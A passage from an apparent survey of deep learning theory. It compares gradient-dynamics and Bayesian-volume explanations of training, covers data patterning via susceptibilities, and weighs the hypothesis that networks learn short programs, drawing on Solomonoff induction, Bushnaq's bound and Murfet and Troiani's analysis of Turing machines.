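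Several theories extend this account. For certain two-layer networks with d inputs, *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) gives the time spent near each saddle as roughly ln d divided by the strength of the next signal. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes training as alternating between plateaus, when dormant neurons slowly align with a new feature, and drops in the loss, when active neurons fit it. Its proof covers diagonal linear networks, such as the small example above. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) analyzes the first escape from a saddle in deeper networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that nobody has established saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training, especially in deeper networks.

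The order of learning alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. In the small example, fitting the strong signal lowers the loss by 0.5 and fitting the weak one lowers it by 0.005. A Bayesian learner therefore also needs far fewer examples to justify the added complexity of fitting the strong signal than the weak one. Both explanations also predict plateaus, sudden drops and a rising λ-hat.

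The starting weights distinguish the dynamical account from the posterior account. If the weights in the example start at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the two parts take 9.2 and 80.6 units of time instead of 4.6 and 34.5. The posterior doesn't depend on the starting weights, so it can't explain the longer plateaus. The missing hexagon also supports the dynamical account, because the posterior moves to the hexagon and SGD doesn't.

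Falls in λ-hat are harder to explain with the dynamical account. In its standard examples, each escape adds to what the network has already learned, so complexity only rises. In the volume account, a network can lower its free energy by reducing λ at the same loss, which would fit the later stages of the regression transformer and grokking. But the volume account doesn't explain when this happens, and weight decay could produce a similar fall. Replacing ridge with the list method also involves more than adding a feature, though that doesn't rule out an explanation from gradient dynamics.

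### Changing the data

Experiments in 2026 tried to steer training as well as follow it. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) choose training data that should make a particular structure more or less likely. They first measure susceptibilities, which describe how a property of the posterior would change with slightly more of one kind of data. To do this without retraining, they sample weights near the trained ones and record how the loss due to one part of the network, such as an attention head, varies together with the loss on one token.

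If μ is a list of such properties, h the mixture of training data and χ the table of susceptibilities, then for small changes

dμ = χ · dh.

Interpretability researchers use this relation to learn about a network's structure from its response to data. Wang and Murfet use it in reverse, choosing a desired change in μ and solving for the smallest change in h that should produce it. Some changes in μ are impossible because no available data affect the property in question.

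They applied this to a language model with 3 million parameters. Giving more weight to the tokens most closely linked to the induction circuit made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. The result shows that susceptibilities identify relevant data, but it isn't evidence for volume over dynamics as the explanation. Dynamics could also explain it, because more examples of a pattern strengthen its signal, which shortens the plateau before a network learns it.

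Their second experiment targets λ directly. Transformers had to classify strings of brackets, and two rules fitted all the training data. One checks whether the brackets are properly nested, as in "(())". The other checks only whether there are as many opening as closing brackets, so it also accepts "())(". Since both rules reach the same loss, the posterior should prefer the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet calculated which strings would raise one rule's λ more than the other's. These strings were almost nested or had almost equal counts. Retraining on adjusted data changed the share of models that learned each rule.

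This is better evidence for the volume account, because the strings to change were chosen in advance using the difference in λ. But it still depends on SGD finding solutions the posterior favours, which Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis. New data also change the gradients from the first step, long before either rule fits perfectly. A decisive experiment would have to change the volume around one solution without changing the early gradients, or the reverse.

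*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies the method to percolation, in which occupied sites on a grid may form a connected path across it. The susceptibilities suggested that data generated with smaller parameter values would help a network learn to produce such paths. Retraining with more of this data sped up learning, and using less slowed it down.

The order of the data can matter too. *What Should Data Teach?* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) moved selected examples to a brief early part of a language model's training without changing the overall collection. The model kept an advantage on held-out text through 100 billion tokens. In a separate experiment on a model with 350 million weights, early training on examples that help a circuit form improved what the model learned afterwards. A posterior over the weights doesn't depend on the order of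 independent examples, so the lasting advantage has to come from the path training took.

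## Whether networks settle on short programs, 2021 to 2026

Some structures that form during training, such as induction heads and the rotation method for modular addition, work like multi-step procedures. In his January 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman generalises from such cases and proposes that deep learning succeeds because training searches for short programs that explain the data.

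### Solomonoff induction

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. It is low for the first million digits of π, because a short program computes them. A million random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff used program length to define an ideal but incomputable learner. It gives each program a prior weight that halves with every extra bit, lowers the weight of programs that predict the data badly, and averages the predictions of all the programs. On any sequence, whatever its source, the learner's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, roughly the length of that predictor's program. If a 1,000-bit program predicts the sequence perfectly, the learner's total loss is at most about 1,000 bits, however long the sequence is.

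A prior can favor short programs without an explicit preference for them. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) uses a uniform prior over programs of one fixed length. If that length is 1,000 bits and a program needs only the first 100, the other 900 can take any values, so 2⁹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings run the same program. A program that needs 110 bits has a share of the strings 1,024 times smaller. The unused bits are like the free weights of a dead neuron, which can change without affecting the network's output.

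### Furman's case

Furman uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs, as logic gates do. Any network fits this description at the level of single multiplications, so he adds that training has to discover the program. He compares the architecture to a chip with a general-purpose grid of logic blocks, and the weights to the configuration that turns the grid into a specific circuit.

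Besides the grokking transformer, his most direct evidence is a 2020 study of the image classifier InceptionV1 by Chris Olah and colleagues. They followed the strong connections between layers and found that a neuron that detects cars receives input from neurons that detect wheels, windows and car bodies in the expected positions. The same edge detectors help recognise wheels, faces and buildings.

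Furman concedes that such clean results are very rare. He replies with a thought experiment, based on an earlier paper, in which neuroscientists study a microprocessor that runs video games. Measuring and disabling single transistors would not lead them to the software, although the chip runs programs. A messy interior therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis. But this also means that current methods could hardly contradict it, so most of the case rests on indirect arguments.

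One of these is about approximation. Furman infers from the depth separation theorems that small networks can represent real targets because the targets can be computed in steps. As with earlier versions of this argument, other structures, such as a low-dimensional surface, could also explain why small networks are enough.

Furman also applies the hypothesis to generalisation. The same network can learn true labels and memorise random ones, which makes sense if training favours short programs, because only the true labels can be produced by a short program. Larger networks should then generalise better, since they widen the search without changing which explanation is shortest. This argument supports a preference for short descriptions, but not specifically for short programs. A smooth function with few bumps also has a short description, and it need not involve any steps or shared parts.

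Finally, networks trained separately often develop similar internal representations. A linear map can often convert the activations of a transformer into those of a convolutional network trained on the same images. Furman suggests that different searches are finding the same few good programs. But the data alone can produce some of this similarity. Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed in 1996 that a linear model learns edge detectors like those in the visual cortex when it must reconstruct patches of photographs from a few components. Furman adds that networks may converge on solutions that are easy for gradient descent to reach, whether or not they are the best.

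### Two gaps in the hypothesis

Furman acknowledges that it isn't clear what a program is in a continuous weight space. A lookup table and the trigonometric method for modular addition give the same answers but are different programs, so a program can't simply be a function. One also can't divide the weight space into regions with one program each, because the network's behaviour changes smoothly along a path between two programs, and no point marks where one mechanism ends and the other begins. Furman tentatively suggests that the degeneracies around a weight setting might identify the program it runs, since a network with dead neurons works like a smaller network.

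The other gap is how gradient descent could find a short program, when known methods of searching for programs take exponential time. With the usual loss functions, the loss would keep falling if the network's outputs could move in a straight line to the right answers. Whether they can depends on the parameter-function map. Furman speculates that programs that share parts lie close together, and that simple programs lie on the way to complex ones. Staircase functions behave this way and full parity doesn't, but no theorem shows whether natural tasks are more like staircase functions or full parity.

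### Bushnaq's bound

Bushnaq derived a guarantee like Solomonoff's for Bayesian learning with neural networks. The learner starts with a uniform prior over a box of weight settings. For each new input it predicts a yes-or-no label by averaging over the posterior, then sees the correct label and updates. The bound compares it with any single setting w* in the box:

learner's total loss ≤ C + Nε + total loss of w*.

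Here N is the number of predictions, losses are in bits, and ε is a tolerance that one can choose freely. Two settings agree if the logarithms of the probabilities they predict differ by at most ε for every possible input and label. C is the number of bits needed to specify the settings that agree with w*:

C = log₂(volume of the box / volume of the settings that agree with w*).

It takes the place of program length in Solomonoff's guarantee.

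The proof adds up the losses of successive predictions. As with the free energy, the sum is the negative logarithm of the average probability that the settings in the box give to all N labels. Dropping the contribution of every setting that doesn't agree with w* can only lower this average. The remaining settings fill a share 2^(−C) of the box, and each gives every label at least 2^(−ε) times the probability that w* gives it. The learner therefore gives the labels at least 2^(−C−Nε) times the probability that w* does, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

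This argument works for any choice of inputs and doesn't require N to be large. Watanabe's theorems assume independent examples from one distribution, because they count settings whose average loss over that distribution is small. Bushnaq counts only settings that agree with w* on every input. If w* is exactly right, these settings fill a smaller volume than Watanabe's, so C is at least as large as the corresponding number of bits in singular learning theory. Bushnaq suggests that C would tend to be smaller, which seems to be a mistake.

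Requiring agreement on every input can make C large. Suppose a network has a single weight w between −10 and 10 and answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). Let w* = 5 and ε = 0.001. If the inputs lie between −10 and 10, C is about 17 bits. Each tenfold widening of this range adds 3.3 bits, and if the range has no limit, C is infinite. Using the bound therefore requires knowing which inputs are possible, but not how often they occur.

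The bound also assumes that the learner keeps receiving correct labels. If it has seen only outdoor photographs of animals, a rule based on the animals and a rule based on their surroundings may both fit what it has seen, and the two can disagree indoors. If C is 1,000 and w* makes no errors, the learner could lose about 1,000 bits indoors, enough for 150 answers in which it gave the correct label a probability of 1%. It would then have learned the right rule from its corrections. A network whose weights stay fixed after training gets no corrections and could repeat the mistake indefinitely.

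The bound holds for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, so it doesn't by itself connect networks to programs. C can track program length only if the architecture can imitate a computer with limited time and memory, and if short programs take up large volumes of weights. Recurrent networks can imitate such a computer, and so can transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq at first expected this ability to be enough but could not prove it. The spare weights must not disturb the computation whatever their values, and in his attempts, meeting this requirement multiplied the program length by a factor greater than 1. The opposite comparison is probably easier, because a computer can simulate a network to any desired precision.

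The proof doesn't apply to gradient descent because it averages over the whole box. The average includes the settings around w* from the start, whether or not a downhill path leads to them from the initial weights. The bound therefore covers even pseudorandom functions, which no efficient training method can find.

### Turing machines as singular points

Other researchers started from actual programs and placed them in a continuous space. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) does this with Turing machines. A Turing machine's program is a table that gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move for each combination of current state and symbol read. The paper replaces each entry with a probability distribution, which a simulator samples each time it consults the entry. An ordinary program is a point where every entry is certain, and nearby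 points represent the same program with occasional errors in reading the table.

The loss on this space is analytic, so singular learning theory applies, and every program that solves the task is a singular point. Entries that the program never uses can often vary without changing the loss, which links a low learning coefficient λ to a short program.

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) show that the geometry also depends on how a program works. One of their machines accepts a string if it contains the letter A. Its table has six rows, which allow 30 different kinds of error. They ran it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters, and found that 24 of the 30 errors never change the answer if they occur alone. For instance, once the machine has found an A, it stays in the accepting state, so writing the wrong symbol doesn't change the answer.

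Two errors that are harmless separately can together produce a wrong answer. On the input A, the machine may wrongly write a B, and the entry for reading B in the accepting state may wrongly send the machine to the rejecting state. If these errors have probabilities u and v and no others occur, the machine gives the wrong answer with probability uv. The loss is then roughly proportional to u²v², as in the cross-shaped example, and λ is 1/2. If each error alone caused a wrong answer on a different input, the loss would behave like u² + v² and λ would be 1. Both cases involve the same number of table entries, so error-correction lowers λ here without making the program shorter.

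Murfet and Troiani prove that if a program corrects every combination of up to c errors of d allowed kinds, then

λ ≤ d / (2(c + 1)).

This lowers the upper bound from 12 to 6 for the 24 harmless errors. The bound of 6 applies only if the other six kinds of error cannot happen. No machine could correct all 30, because after the last step there is no time left to repair a wrong final state.

Two programs that compute the same function can therefore have different λ, and with enough data the posterior favours the one with the lower λ. This partly explains what distinguishes programs in a continuous space, at least for Turing machines, but not how to find them. Clift and colleagues found programs for simple tasks by sampling from the posterior, and they note that gradient descent has trouble finding solutions in such spaces.

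The geometry also depends on the simulator. Murfet and Troiani describe one that recognises part of a program and looks up the result instead of running it. Errors in that part then have no effect, so the geometry doesn't reflect its structure. Kolmogorov complexity has a milder form of this problem. Changing the programming language changes a program's length by at most the length of a translator between the languages. A 10,000-bit translator matters little with millions of labels, but it can easily reverse the order of a 100-bit program and a 200-bit one. No theorem sets even this kind of limit for λ, so a program can only be called simple relative to a given architecture.

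### Short programs that take too long

Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob debated the hypothesis in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* before Bushnaq published his bound. Vaintrob objected that training prefers efficient solutions only among small modifications of what the network already computes. A chain of such modifications has to connect a typical starting point to the final solution. He believes the solution a Bayesian learner would favour is never learnable this way on an interesting real task.

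Hänni added that a short program need not have a small circuit, because the program may run for a long time. A program that repeats a 1,000-bit instruction 50 times needs little more than 1,000 bits, but a network with separate weights in each layer needs 50 copies of the instruction, or about 50,000 bits. A different method that takes 20,000 bits and only three steps would be a much longer program but would need fewer bits in this network. If the loop runs a million times, an ordinary network doesn't have enough layers to run it.

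Networks of fixed depth should therefore favour fast computation, even when a slower method has a much shorter description. Recurrent networks and chains of thought reuse the same weights at every step, which narrows the difference. For ordinary networks, Hänni considers circuits a better comparison than programs, but he notes that nobody has worked out whether a uniform prior over circuits favours simple functions as reliably as one over programs.

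### Shared parts, backups and exceptions

These accounts imply different structures inside a trained network. If training finds short programs, a part used for several tasks should appear once and be shared, as the edge detectors in InceptionV1 are. A fixed-depth network would still have to repeat a part that it uses at several successive steps.

A preference for low λ often favours sharing too, because separate copies have to be accurate in more directions. Murfet and Troiani also show how one might detect sharing. If a program handles two groups of inputs by separate routes, the mixed second derivatives between the entries of one route and those of the other are zero, while a shared part can have non-zero mixed derivatives with both. Gradient descent gives a weaker reason to share, because although a feature learned early is available for later tasks, two copies that form at the same time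 may both survive.

In a minimal program, a second copy of a part wastes bits, but its effect on λ depends on how the copies work together. Suppose a part fails with probability u and the loss is u², so λ is 1/2. If a backup that fails with probability v takes over when the first part fails, the loss is u²v². This leaves λ at 1/2 but raises the multiplicity from 1 to 2, so the posterior slightly favours having the backup. With three copies and a perfectly reliable majority vote, an error requires two copies to fail, and λ rises to 3/4, so the posterior would favour using one copy and ignoring the other two. Murfet and Troiani likewise caution that adding error correction may or may not lower λ, depending on which errors are possible.

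Gradient descent may produce copies simply because many neurons start in a position to learn the same thing. Lucius and colleagues discuss networks trained on group operations, such as modular addition. From what Vaintrob had told him, Hänni thought it plausible that these networks add up many small circuits, each only somewhat better than chance. Such a sum looks unlike a single short program. Hänni compares it to Solomonoff's learner, which also combines the predictions of many programs.

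Whether a network memorises an exception should depend on how many bits that saves. Suppose a rule gets 990 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels right. Listing the ten exceptions takes 78 bits, so the shortest program contains the list unless an extra clause of fewer than 78 bits covers them. Memorising an exception lowers the free energy only if the exception recurs. With a million examples, each ordinary direction that must be set accurately adds about 10 bits to the free energy. If storing an exception takes ten such directions and the rule gives the correct label a probability of only 1%, storing it lowers the free energy after about 15 occurrences.

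Both calculations predict a general rule plus a store of exceptions. Gradient descent can also leave stored answers for cases the rule already gets right, as it does during grokking before weight decay removes them. If these answers remained at the end of training, they would be evidence against the short-program account, but they would be compatible with a low λ as long as they acted as backups.
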